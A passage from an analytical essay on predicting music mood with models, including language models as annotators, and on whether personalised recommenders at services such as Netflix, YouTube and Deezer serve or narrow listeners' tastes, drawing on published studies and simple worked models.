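Language models need suitable training for this task. Hasumi and Naptali tried two small open models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, without further training, and both did far worse than guessing the average. On DEAM, Qwen2-Audio had an R² of −3.47 for arousal. The researchers first trained their own model to imitate correctly worded answers, which gave it an R² of 0.38 for arousal and 0.26 for valence. They then had it generate several ratings for each song and rewarded it according to how close each one was to the correct rating, which raised the scores to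 those in the table. The reward directly penalises ratings for being far from the correct one, which imitation training does not do.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can also replace the people who supply the labels. In *Exploring the Feasibility of LLMs for Automated Music Emotion Annotation*, Yang, McCormack and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort classical piano pieces into the four mood quadrants. The model received each piece's title, composer and text from websites about it, but no audio. Three experts listened to 400 of the pieces, and the researchers used their majority opinion as the correct answer.

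GPT-4o matched the majority judgement of three experts 71% of the time, while the individual experts matched it 81% to 87% of the time. This comparison favours the experts, because each expert's own vote helped to decide the majority. However skilled they were, all three counted as right when they agreed, and two of the three counted as right when they outvoted the other.

Comparing individual annotators is fairer. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of experts averaged 0.561, and GPT-4o paired with each expert averaged 0.556. Given only text about the music, GPT-4o therefore agreed with an expert almost as well as another expert did. With only the title and composer, its accuracy fell to 57%, so the website text helped. It would probably do worse on pieces that are obscure or unusual for their composer.

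Agreement between language models is weaker evidence that their ratings are right, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. In *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (Liyanarachchi, Tran and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral students and three older models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3) rated 652 lines of lyrics. The valence ratings of Gemini and Llama had a correlation of 0.69, but those of GPT-4 and one of the students had a correlation of only 0.29.

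Developers will be tempted to use model labels anyway because they are so much cheaper. The researchers estimated that labelling about 42,000 lines would cost A$87,500 with human annotators and less than A$75 in language model fees, excluding the cost of setting up and checking the system.

### Why valence is harder

Music with high arousal, meaning it sounds energetic, tends to be loud and fast, and software can measure both. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that valence, or how pleasant music sounds, has few such obvious signs and that listeners disagree about it more.

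Simple accuracy figures can hide this difference. When Li and colleagues reduced each label to above or below zero, their model was right 83% of the time for arousal and 78% for valence. But 68% of the valence labels were positive, so a model that always answered "pleasant" would have scored 68%. For arousal, always answering "low energy" would have scored only 56%. Their model therefore beat a constant answer by 27 percentage points for arousal but only 10 for valence.

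One exception is an earlier model cited by Hasumi and Naptali, which predicted valence better than arousal on DEAM, scoring 0.62 for valence and 0.52 for arousal. It combined a music encoder with a chord-recognition system, which may have supplied some of the information about valence that loudness and tempo lack.

Outside music, valence can be easier to rate than arousal. In Yannakakis and Martínez's *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation*, four people rated the emotions of people in videos and agreed more on valence than on arousal. People's faces often show whether they are happy or upset, a cue that piano recordings lack.

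### What the music expresses and what the listener feels

"This song is sad" can mean that the song expresses sadness or that it makes the listener sad. Researchers call the first "perceived emotion" and the second "felt emotion". The two can differ, as when someone who loves mournful music feels delighted by a song they would label very sad.

Mood datasets usually record perceived emotion, meaning the emotion people hear in the music rather than the one they feel. *The Emotions That We Perceive in Music* (Gómez Cañón, Herrera and Cano, 2019) gives two reasons for this choice. Perceived emotion depends less on the listener's own mood and surroundings, and people rate it fairly consistently. This makes the labels easier to predict but less useful to someone who wants to feel better. If Mara asks for something cheerful after a bad day, a song correctly labelled cheerful might still irritate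 her.

Listeners often disagree even about perceived emotion. Gómez Cañón and colleagues asked 126 listeners how strongly 22 pop and rock excerpts expressed each of 11 emotions. They measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that uses only the order of the answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was about 0.4 for joy and just under that for peace, but about 0.06 for surprise and transcendence. A model trained on such labels to predict transcendence would have almost nothing consistent to learn.

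Some of the disagreement seems to depend on what listeners paid attention to. People who said they understood the lyrics agreed more about sadness than people who did not (0.32 compared with 0.23), but less about anger (0.28 compared with 0.38). Perhaps people who miss the words of an aggressive-sounding song all judge it by its sound, while people who follow the words have more to disagree about.

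### How human disagreement limits accuracy

People also disagree about genre. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) describes an experiment in which people sorted songs into 19 genres and scored between 26% and 71%. A model that scores 70% on such a task may do about as well as the best human listeners.

People are also inconsistent in their own judgements. Flexer and colleagues had listeners judge the similarity of pieces of music on two occasions, and each person's answers matched their own earlier ones only slightly better than they matched other people's. Xavier Amatriain and colleagues found similar inconsistency in 2009 when they asked people to rate the same films more than once.

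This affects how much a service can gain from personalising its predictions. If Mara's ratings of calmness differ from Tom's but stay the same from month to month, a separate model for each of them can learn the difference. If her ratings change from month to month as much as they differ from Tom's, a personal model has little to learn.

Listeners' judgements of mood may be more stable than their judgements of similarity. Yang and colleagues asked 22 volunteers from their 2008 study to label the same clips again two months after the first test. More than half of the new labels differed from the old ones by less than 0.1, which means they were identical, because the scale had 11 levels from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.2. Different listeners' labels for one song typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which suggests that some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

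The team used the repeated labels to estimate the highest R² any model could reach, and got 0.81 for arousal and 0.59 for valence. These limits are probably too low for this model, because they reflect how much one person's answers vary. The model was predicting the average of more than ten people's answers, and averaging cancels much of the random variation. For the same reason, a good model can match the average opinion better than a typical listener does, but it may still be poor at predicting what any particular listener would say.

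### Comparing instead of rating

Some of this noise may come from asking people for numerical ratings. Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso argue in *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* that people are better at comparing two experiences than at rating each one. They draw on a psychological theory from the 1940s that people judge each experience against a baseline formed by earlier ones. If Mara has just heard five thrash metal songs, she may rate an ordinary rock song 4 for calmness. After five lullabies, she might rate the same song 2. Asking which of two songs is calmer makes the reference point explicit and the same for everyone.

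Studies in several fields have tested whether people judge more reliably by comparing things than by rating them. In one series, people reported the intensity of emotions either as numbers or by saying which of two was stronger and by how much. The comparisons had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.98 and the numbers 0.82 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. In music, people found ranking songs easier than rating them, and their rankings changed less than their ratings when they repeated the task. The systems trained on those rankings are ordinal, because they learn only which songs rank above others.

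Yannakakis and Martínez tested the idea on video. Four annotators watched five videos twice. On one viewing they moved a point continuously around the valence-arousal plane, and on the other they clicked only when they noticed a change, such as "more pleasant". The annotators agreed with each other more when clicking, with Krippendorff's alpha reaching 0.41 for valence.

Part of this advantage came from how the researchers analysed the data. When they converted the continuous ratings into rises and falls, agreement on arousal became about as high as with the clicks. Researchers who already have ratings can therefore get some of the benefit by converting them in the same way. Agreement on valence remained much lower than with the clicks, which suggests that asking people to report changes directly also helped.

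The experiment was very small, with only four annotators, all researchers in related fields. Coarser answers can also produce more agreement simply because there are fewer ways to differ. When the experimenters checked this by treating the eight kinds of click as unordered categories, agreement on valence fell to between 0.27 and 0.29, still higher than for the continuous ratings. Having fewer options therefore explains only part of the gain.

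Yannakakis and colleagues warn that the result for emotional intensity may not carry over to other scales. Several of the studies they cite test different ways of training a model on the same ratings, so they don't show that people give better answers when they compare items instead of rating them.

Comparing songs in pairs can also take a lot of work, since a hundred songs make 4,950 possible pairs and a thousand make 499,500. Algorithms can choose a small share of the pairs and estimate the rest of the ranking, but a ranking alone does not show how calm any song is. The calmest track on a thrash metal album may not be calm enough to help someone sleep. Yannakakis and colleagues recommend including fixed reference examples, so that a song's position relative to them shows its level.

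### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also score well without learning the judgement its designers intended. Sturm and Flexer show this with Ballroom, a collection of 698 short recordings labelled with eight dance styles, such as waltz and tango. Researchers have often used it to test whether software can recognise rhythm. Sturm and Flexer trained seven simple models, which labelled 66% to 72% of the recordings correctly, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

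But the recordings came from a website that sold music for dance competitions, whose rules fix the tempo of each dance. A model could therefore identify many of the dances from tempo alone. Sturm and Flexer made the test recordings faster or slower without changing their pitch or rhythm. A listener would still recognise a slightly slower waltz as a waltz, but the models' accuracy changed with the tempo, so they had been relying on it.

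One genre system took a stranger shortcut, relying on sounds too low for people to hear, which seem to have got into the data during collection. In another experiment, filtering the audio could lower a genre model's accuracy to chance or raise it to 100%, although listeners still clearly heard the same genre.

Overlap between the training and test data can also inflate a score. If songs from one album appear in both, a model can score well by recognising the album's production style instead of its genre. The mood scores for Memo2496 may be inflated in a similar way. Li and colleagues' released data contain 92,092 examples from 2,496 tracks, so the scores would be too high if examples from one track ended up in both sets.

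Testing a model on a new collection can expose such shortcuts, and genre models often do much worse on new collections. They may also do worse because annotators for different collections use words such as "rock" differently. Changing one feature at a time, as in the tempo experiment, makes the cause easier to identify.

### What averaging removes

Most of these systems are trained and tested on a single label for each item, even when people gave very different answers. Suppose seven listeners rate a song's valence at 0.6 and three rate it at −0.8. The average is 0.18, which would label the song almost neutral even though no listener rated it that way. Using the majority opinion would label the song pleasant and discard the other three ratings.

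Testing against the average has the same problem, because a model that correctly predicted −0.8 for listeners like those three would be scored as making a large error. A model can therefore look accurate while being consistently wrong about a minority.

Some methods of combining labels give more weight to annotators who agree with the others. Liyanarachchi and colleagues used one that gave the most typical of their three annotators a weight of 0.36 and the most unusual 0.29. This is sensible if the unusual annotator was careless, but if that person understood the lyrics differently, it makes a minority response count for even less.

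Yang and colleagues suggested in 2008 that services could train separate models for groups of similar listeners, for example by age or personality. Kotkov and colleagues distinguish between predicting how strongly a tag applies to a film and how strongly a particular person would say it applies, although they tested only the first. A threshold model can also reflect disagreement among listeners, because it gives a probability for each label. But a service would still need some of Mara's own answers to know whether she would agree with the seven listeners or the three.

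## The case for giving people what they are predicted to like

Predictions about what any one person will like are often wrong, but people who defend personalised recommendation argue that they only have to be better than what the person would find alone. In a large catalogue, they argue, people find very little by themselves.

### Too much to search

Netflix offers its American subscribers about 7,000 films and series. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, reported that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. That is less than 0.3% of the catalogue. The member is unlikely to find any other film without already knowing to search for it.

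On this view, good predictions save Mara the effort of looking and lead her to things she would have chosen had she known about them, such as the piano trio. They also help make works with small audiences available. A television channel has few slots and needs a large audience for each, while a streaming service can carry a film that suits one viewer in a thousand if it can find those viewers.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt used an "effective catalogue size" to measure how widely viewing was spread across videos. It is close to 1 if one video gets nearly all the viewing, and equals the number of videos if they all get the same amount. In one comparison, it was about four times as large with personalised ranking as with ranking by popularity. They point out that random suggestions might spread viewing just as widely, so they put more weight on the finding that members played a substantially larger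 share of personalised recommendations than of those ranked by popularity.

### Stable tastes

The view also rests on the economic premise that people's tastes stay the same while their circumstances change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for changes in prices, income, information or skill when someone's behaviour changes. They concede that nobody can prove this assumption directly, but defend it as more useful because an economist who attributes a change to taste stops looking for its cause.

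Music is one of their own examples. In their model, people want "music appreciation" (M), which they produce from listening time (t) and skill (S):

M = M(t, S).

Listening builds skill, which makes each later hour more rewarding. Suppose an hour of jazz gives Mara one unit of appreciation at first and two units after a year. A unit then takes her 30 minutes instead of 60, so she consumes more of it, as she might buy more of something when its price falls. She listens for 90 minutes if she now chooses three units, or 45 if she chooses only one and a half. Either way, her underlying desire for appreciation hasn't changed.

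Stigler and Becker treat advertising as information that changes people's beliefs, correct or incorrect, about what they will get from a product, but not their tastes. On this view, if a recommendation got Mara to play the trio, she would have learned from it about something she was already disposed to like.

They explain habit by the cost of searching. A shopper who has found a good price can keep going back to the same seller for a while, although the result of the search slowly goes out of date. The cheapest number of purchases between searches is roughly

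r = √(2C / δp),

where C is the cost of a search, p is the price and δ is the rate at which the price creeps up between searches. If a search costs a quarter as much, the shopper should search twice as often. By analogy, a recommender that makes new music easier to find should lead people to explore more and repeat themselves less.

An essay on Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker eliminate changes of taste only by definition, calling them changes in "consumption capital", their term for acquired skill. Most people would say that Mara's preference has shifted toward jazz. Stigler and Becker can agree that she has become more disposed to choose it, because the desire they hold fixed is for appreciation in general. Their theory even explains how recommenders could shape people. If a service plays Mara jazz every evening for a year, she builds up skill in jazz and none in folk, so jazz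 becomes the better choice for her, though folk might have become the better choice if the service had started with that.

### Learning or loss

When people's listening narrows over time, it can look like they are learning what they like or like they are losing variety. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) analyses listening histories from the music site Last.fm. The data cover 15 years and more than 40,000 users, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*. Listeners explored more artists and genres as they moved from adolescence into adulthood, then settled into a narrower and more personal range. Older listeners still played new music but kept returning to songs from their youth.

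Alan Said, one of the researchers, says that adults have usually found a style they identify with. This fits well with Stigler and Becker's theory that people sample widely, learn what rewards them and then search less. Older people also have fewer years left to enjoy a new skill, so they have less reason to acquire one.

Someone who sees a loss can argue from the same data that these listeners stopped hearing about music they would have loved. The data fit both accounts because they don't show what people would have played if offered other options. They also span only 15 years, which is too short to track one person from adolescence to retirement, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between generations.

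A service could test this by playing folk to Mara after she has settled on jazz. If she loves it, she had been missing something. If she doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because on Stigler and Becker's account she may not enjoy an unfamiliar style much until she has had some practice listening to it.

### What personalisation adds at Netflix

To measure what a recommender adds, researchers have to estimate what people would have watched without it. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) did this for Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. Five of the six researchers worked for the company and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

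Their model treats each day as a choice between every title in the catalogue and watching nothing. A title's score for a user is

score = A · B + recommendation bonus + random variation.

A and B are lists of numbers for the user and the title, as in matrix factorisation, and multiplying them gives an estimate of how much the user wants the title. Here, a neural network computes A from what the user has watched. The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently Netflix displays it. The user picks the option with the highest score.

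Because of the random variation, the model gives each option a probability. An option's weight is e raised to the power of its score, excluding the random part, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Watching nothing has a weight of 1. In an invented example, all other titles together also have a weight of 1, and recommending a documentary adds 1.1 to its score. Without the recommendation, Tom's score for the documentary is −3 and Mara's is −1. The recommendation raises the chance that Tom watches it from about 2% to 7%, and the chance that Mara does from about 16% to 36%.

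Separating the effect of a recommendation from the user's own wishes is hard because Netflix recommends titles to people who already seem likely to watch them. But Netflix also varies its recommendations at random to learn about its users. The researchers assumed that once they had accounted for the data available to the recommender, any remaining differences in what people saw were unrelated to what they wanted. They fitted the model to data from about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025, then simulated three simpler recommenders.

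| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Personalisation raises engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, by about 14% compared with showing everyone the most popular titles. The researchers also simulated matrix factorisation, which Netflix used a decade earlier, but their version was basic and untuned, so the comparison may exaggerate the progress since then.

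The measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. A 42.5% rise is equivalent to spreading viewing evenly over about 30% fewer titles, but the Gini coefficient changed by about 1% or less. Both measures describe the diversity of viewing across all viewers together, not the diversity of what each person watches.

To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. The researchers then measured what viewers watched instead of the demoted titles. If the demoted titles lost 100 viewings and another title gained 20, that title's "diversion ratio" was 20%. The model's predicted ratios correlated with the measured ones at 0.86.

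The model therefore predicts fairly well the effects of changes to recommendations about as large as those Netflix routinely tests. But no group went without personalisation, so the estimated 12% loss depends on the model still working for a much larger change. The researchers think they may have underestimated the loss, because users would trust a worse recommender less. But users might also search harder if the suggestions got worse, which would reduce the loss.

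The researchers also compared how likely a user is to watch a title Netflix has recommended to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap arose because Netflix had picked people who were already more likely to watch. The boost an average user would get from the recommendation accounted for 7%, and the extra boost among the people Netflix picked accounted for 42%. Part of that extra boost follows from the model's design, which gives a title the same bonus for every user. As with Mara and the documentary, that bonus has a larger effect on someone who is already fairly likely to watch.

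Moderately popular titles gained the most from this targeting. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) explains that proven hits such as *Stranger Things* need little extra promotion, while obscure titles appeal only to very specific audiences. This weakens the claim that personalisation helps the least-known titles most.

### What viewing figures leave out

Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much users benefit. Choosing to play a title shows that someone preferred it at that moment to their other options, including turning Netflix off, but not whether they were glad afterwards. The model also treats everything they could have done instead of watching Netflix, such as sleeping or seeing friends, as a single option.

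Viewing figures can also understate the benefit. If Mara finds a film in one minute instead of twenty, she is better off, but Netflix records the same viewing. The figures can overstate the benefit if the next episode starts while she is deciding whether to go to bed, because she watches more and may regret it.

Subscriptions are somewhat better evidence, because people pay for them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that Netflix reduced monthly cancellations by several percentage points over years of work on personalisation. But people can find the whole service worth its price and still regret some of what it led them to watch.

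### What people would have chosen anyway

Defenders of recommenders also argue that critics blame these systems for choices people would have made anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Counting clicks credits the recommender with the visit to the hat's page, but a shopper who needed a hat might well have searched for one. Estimates based on click counts, which credit recommenders with roughly 10% to 30% of site activity, are therefore probably too high. Critics can overestimate the harm recommenders do by making the same mistake.

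Much of the evidence comes from studies of political content on YouTube. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of such channels. Nearly half of the visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube, including social media, though the share was almost as high for ordinary videos. Only 3% of participants followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without already subscribing to a channel of that type. The study does not show how subscribers first found these channels, so earlier recommendations may have led some of them there.

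In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used bots to imitate real viewers. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then continued with what the person had actually watched, while the others followed recommendations by fixed rules, such as always playing the top suggestion. The bots that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan on average, especially when they had copied people who watched a lot of far-right content.

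This is good evidence that YouTube was not pulling passive viewers toward extremes, at least on desktop computers after its 2019 algorithm change. It is weaker evidence about active viewers. Someone can pick the most partisan of 30 suggestions only because the recommender offered it, but the researchers attribute the difference between that person's viewing and the bots' to the person's preference. Other platforms may behave differently. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to bots leaned Republican.

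Much of the repetition in people's music listening comes from their own choices. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) studied 8,639 paying subscribers to the streaming service Deezer in France. Listeners chose 79% of plays themselves, through searches, favourites and their own playlists. Algorithms supplied 14% and Deezer's editors 7%. The people who relied most on their own choices also repeated songs the most. However, they may have discovered some of those songs through recommendations, because a recommended song counts as the listener's own choice once they save it to a playlist.

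### Whose taste to follow

Suppose a service predicts that Mara would most enjoy another jazz trio but plays her an opera because its editors think opera would broaden her. Defenders of recommender systems call this paternalism because the editors have put their taste in place of hers. Stigler and Becker make a similar point in an aside defining "good" music as "music that educated people like".

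They apply the argument even to heroin, claiming that stopping someone who accurately foresees the harm and chooses to use the drug anyway leaves that person worse off by their own standards. Accurate foresight is a demanding condition, and the argument does not cover someone who opens a video app intending to watch for five minutes and is surprised to find herself still watching at midnight.

Replacing predictions with human judgement may not broaden people's tastes. Villermet and colleagues found that Deezer's editors favoured popular artists, while its algorithms leaned toward less popular ones. Most of the French radio stations they examined repeated songs more than Deezer's users did, although two public stations, FIP and France Musique, were more varied than any group of users.

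The charge of paternalism is strongest when a service hides what people would choose. It is weaker if the service adds an unfamiliar song that Mara can skip, and it doesn't apply if she asked for more variety. The charge also applies to recommenders, because they already reflect other people's priorities, for example through Yandex's choice of weights and Spotify's commissions.

### What the view assumes

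The case for giving people what they are predicted to like assumes that predicted responses track what people value. A model trained on what people play predicts what they will play, so the argument holds only if what people play is a fair guide to what they would endorse on reflection. Researchers can test this by asking people.

This case also assumes that recommendation leaves people's values largely intact. If a service could change Mara's preferences to suit its catalogue, satisfying them would no longer show that it had served her. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports somewhat reassuring results from four experiments with just under 9,000 people on a YouTube-like site. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes in the short term, but the experiments could not rule out effects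 from longer exposure.

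## The case that prediction narrows taste

Critics of recommenders argue that a service partly creates the tastes it appears to discover, because it learns from people's responses to its own choices. The mildest version is that the service's picture of Mara's taste narrows while her taste stays as broad as it was. A stronger version is that she never finds out what else she would enjoy, because the service never plays it to her. The strongest is that repeated exposure changes what she likes. Researchers have developed all three mainly through simulations and mathematical models, so the conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about how people and services behave.

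### Two genres and one feedback loop

Suppose Mara likes jazz and folk equally and plays every song to the end. A service gives each genre a starting weight of 1. It picks the genre of each song at random, in proportion to the weights, and adds 1 to that genre's weight after she plays the song. The first song is equally likely to be jazz or folk. If it is jazz, the weights become 2 and 1, so the next song has a two-thirds chance of being jazz.

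Early luck doesn't even out. After two songs, the chance that both were jazz is ½ × ⅔, or one-third. The chance that both were folk is the same, which leaves one-third for one of each. The pattern continues, so after 100 songs every number of jazz songs from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Jazz's share of the plays eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. One genre has a 50% chance of ending up with more than three-quarters of the plays, and a 20% chance of ending up with more than nine-tenths. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

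Starting with more information makes the result less arbitrary. If the service had begun with a weight of 10 for each genre, perhaps after asking Mara what she liked, jazz's long-run share would typically fall within about 11 percentage points of 50%.

The outcome is more extreme if the service always plays the genre with the greater weight and chooses at random only when the weights are equal. It then keeps playing whichever genre it chose for the first song. If that was jazz, the service's records after a thousand songs show someone who plays only jazz, and a model that predicts she will play jazz is right every time.

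The service goes wrong by counting how many songs Mara plays in each genre without counting how many it offered her. If it has offered her 90 jazz songs and 10 folk songs and she has finished them all, the counts favour jazz by nine to one, but her completion rate is 100% for both. Comparing completion rates would fix the estimate as long as the service kept playing both genres. But if Mara skipped her first folk song because the phone rang, a service that always played the genre with the higher rate would put folk at 0% and never play it again.

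### Retraining on the recommender's own data

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes were fixed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one item they had not used before. Users knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but they paid less attention to items further down the list. They would pick the tenth item over the first only if it looked about six times as good, so the recommender influenced their choices mostly through the order of the list.

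The researchers tested four common recommendation methods: overall popularity, matching items' attributes to the user, matrix factorisation, and following the user's social connections. They compared these with a random order and an ideal recommender that had access to how much each user would enjoy every item. In one version of the test, the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90, using data that its own earlier recommendations had influenced.

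The researchers measured how alike people's choices became by pairing each user with the one the recommender represented as most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had used by the number at least one of them had used. If Mara and Tom have each played ten songs and five are the same, their overlap is 5/15, or one-third. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway, so they subtracted the overlap the same users had under ideal recommendations.

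When the recommender trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, overlap kept rising under every method except random order, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Randomly chosen pairs of users also became more alike, most of all when the recommender ranked items by popularity.

Users who fell further short of the enjoyment that ideal recommendations would have given them generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. The recommender may have been treating people with unusual tastes as if they were more typical. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe how such a gap between users can grow. People whose preferences the model predicts poorly get less relevant suggestions and engage less, which leaves the model with less data about them.

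Chaney and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop leads users to consume a narrower range of items, but their simulation mainly shows users' choices becoming more alike, which is a loss of collective diversity. The simulation cannot show one person consuming fewer different items, because every user picks one item per round and never repeats any. It also cannot show tastes narrowing, because it holds them fixed.

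In a preliminary test, the researchers found that giving more weight in the training data to choices the recommender had made unlikely could both raise enjoyment and reduce overlap. This is similar to comparing Mara's completion rates instead of her play counts. But De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor concentrates attention at the top of a list, where small differences in score can become large differences in what people see.

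### What people never find out

In these examples, Mara knows what she likes. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, instead study a person who has fixed tastes but has to discover them through experience. Each thing she consumes is a bundle of features, and her enjoyment is

enjoyment = baseline + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + random variation,

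where x is how much of a feature the bundle contains and β is how much that feature is really worth to her. She notices only her total enjoyment. The model assumes that she works out the separate values by fitting a linear regression to everything she has consumed so far.

Mara does not always learn more about her taste by listening to more music. Suppose a service has played her 100 slow tracks with a saxophone and one fast track with a saxophone. She knows precisely how much she enjoys the combination, but only the fast track helps her tell which part of it she enjoys. If σ² is the variance of the random part of her enjoyment, the variance of her estimate for each feature is still about σ². Five slow tracks without a saxophone and five fast tracks with one would have reduced it to a fifth of that, with about a tenth as many tracks. Without the fast track, she could never separate the two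 features, however many slow saxophone tracks she heard.

Learning can also stop when two mistakes cancel out. Suppose a saxophone is really worth 1 point to Mara and a slow tempo is worth 3, but she believes each is worth 2. A slow saxophone track gives her the 4 points she expected, so she has no reason to revise either belief. She keeps undervaluing slow folk songs, though she would discover the mistake if she heard some.

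A provider that knew Mara's mistakes could choose such bundles deliberately. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider without this knowledge can still slow her learning, most effectively by repeating the combinations that already dominate her history. They connect this to recommenders' tendency to favour popular items. A provider that doesn't know what she gets wrong can teach her about herself fastest by choosing bundles that break up the combinations she usually hears.

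This model challenges the argument that people's choices show what is good for them. Mara chooses according to her estimates, and the service has influenced which estimates she could correct. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) makes a related point about whole music markets. It treats musical taste as a learning process that can adapt to an impoverished environment. When taste has adapted in this way, people's choices are not a reliable way to judge that environment.

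In the model, Mara remembers everything perfectly and reasons like a statistician, but the provider picks every bundle she hears. A real listener who suspects she might like slow folk songs can look for some, though she is less likely to if she doesn't know the style exists.

### When exposure changes the listener

In the strongest version of the argument, playing a song changes how much Mara likes that kind of music. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, ask when this would drive her interest to an extreme. They distinguish two effects that people often confuse. In a "filter bubble", the system shows her a limited selection, while in an "echo chamber", repeated exposure strengthens or weakens her interest.

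They call an interest weakly degenerate if repeated exposure is certain to carry it past any given distance from its starting point sooner or later. It is strongly degenerate if it also eventually stays beyond that distance for good. Weak degeneracy requires only that the interest always have some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Mara's interest would qualify if a coin toss moved it up or down one step after every song, even though it would keep returning to where it began. Weak degeneracy therefore doesn't require a feedback loop.

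For strong degeneracy to occur, another exposure must, on average, raise Mara's interest by at least some fixed amount when it is already very high, and lower it by at least some fixed amount when it is very low. There must also be a limit to how much one exposure can change her interest.

In one simulation, a service showed a user five items at a time, and the user was more likely to click on items that interested them. For some items, clicking raised the user's interest a little and not clicking lowered it. With every recommender except one that chose at random, the items shown and the user's strongest interests both quickly narrowed to the five items with the strongest reinforcement.

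More accurate prediction made narrowing happen faster. A recommender that was given the user's exact interests caused narrowing sooner than two standard methods that had to learn them by trial and error. The only faster recommender had data on which items reinforced interest most strongly and always showed those.

For about half the items, a click instead lowered the user's interest, as boredom would. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but under their own rule this happens only with items where a click raises interest. Interest in the others keeps drifting back toward the middle.

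For those items, random suggestions usually slow the process without stopping it, and they can also speed it up by helping the service find the items that reinforce interest most. The researchers instead recommend a steady supply of new items, so that the service can limit how often it shows each one. This is easier for songs than for genres. A service can add new jazz recordings every week, but if Mara's interest grows in jazz as a whole rather than in particular recordings, each new one is another exposure to jazz.

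Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe the drift geometrically. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. The person's liking for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each play,

new taste = taste + η × liking × item,

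rescaled to length 1. The number η sets how strongly one play affects the person. Taste turns toward an item the person likes and away from one they dislike.

Suppose Mara's liking for the piano trio starts at 0.1, so she barely likes it, and η is 0.1. If the service plays nothing else, her liking reaches 0.70 after 24 plays and more than 0.99 after 50. If it had started at −0.1, 50 plays would have taken it below −0.99. In this model, a service that wants high ratings only has to find something Mara likes slightly and keep playing it. Her ratings would end up just as high with another artist she slightly liked at the start, so high ratings do not show that the service chose well.

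If jazz and folk are at right angles, each jazz song multiplies the jazz part of Mara's taste by 1 + η relative to the folk part, so the shift in her taste depends on how many more jazz songs than folk songs she has heard. With η at 0.1, seven extra jazz songs nearly double the ratio of jazz to folk in her taste. Equal numbers leave the ratio unchanged, even if she already preferred jazz. Dean and Morgenstern use the same idea to design a recommender that keeps a person's taste roughly unchanged by choosing a mix of items whose effects cancel out. This works if the catalogue is varied enough and the service has or can estimate the person's original taste.

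This kind of drift doesn't require personalisation. Dean and Morgenstern build on a model by Hązła and colleagues in which everyone receives the same randomly chosen content, and the population still splits into two opposite camps. By this reasoning, a radio station could also polarise its listeners.

A recommender can still make the drift worse by showing people more of what they already lean toward. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies an algorithm designed as if tastes were fixed, even though its recommendations change them. The more it relies on its existing estimates of what people like, rather than trying other items, the more it can polarise their preferences. Under some conditions it still learns those preferences correctly, so an accurate model doesn't show that the service left people's tastes unchanged. Researchers at Facebook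 (2021) found similar polarisation in their own model, in which a user's chance of liking an item moved toward certainty if they favoured it at the start and toward zero if they didn't.

The weak point of all these models is that the researchers assume the rule for how exposure changes taste. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that how people's interests really change is usually unknown.

### Accurate predictions for a bored listener

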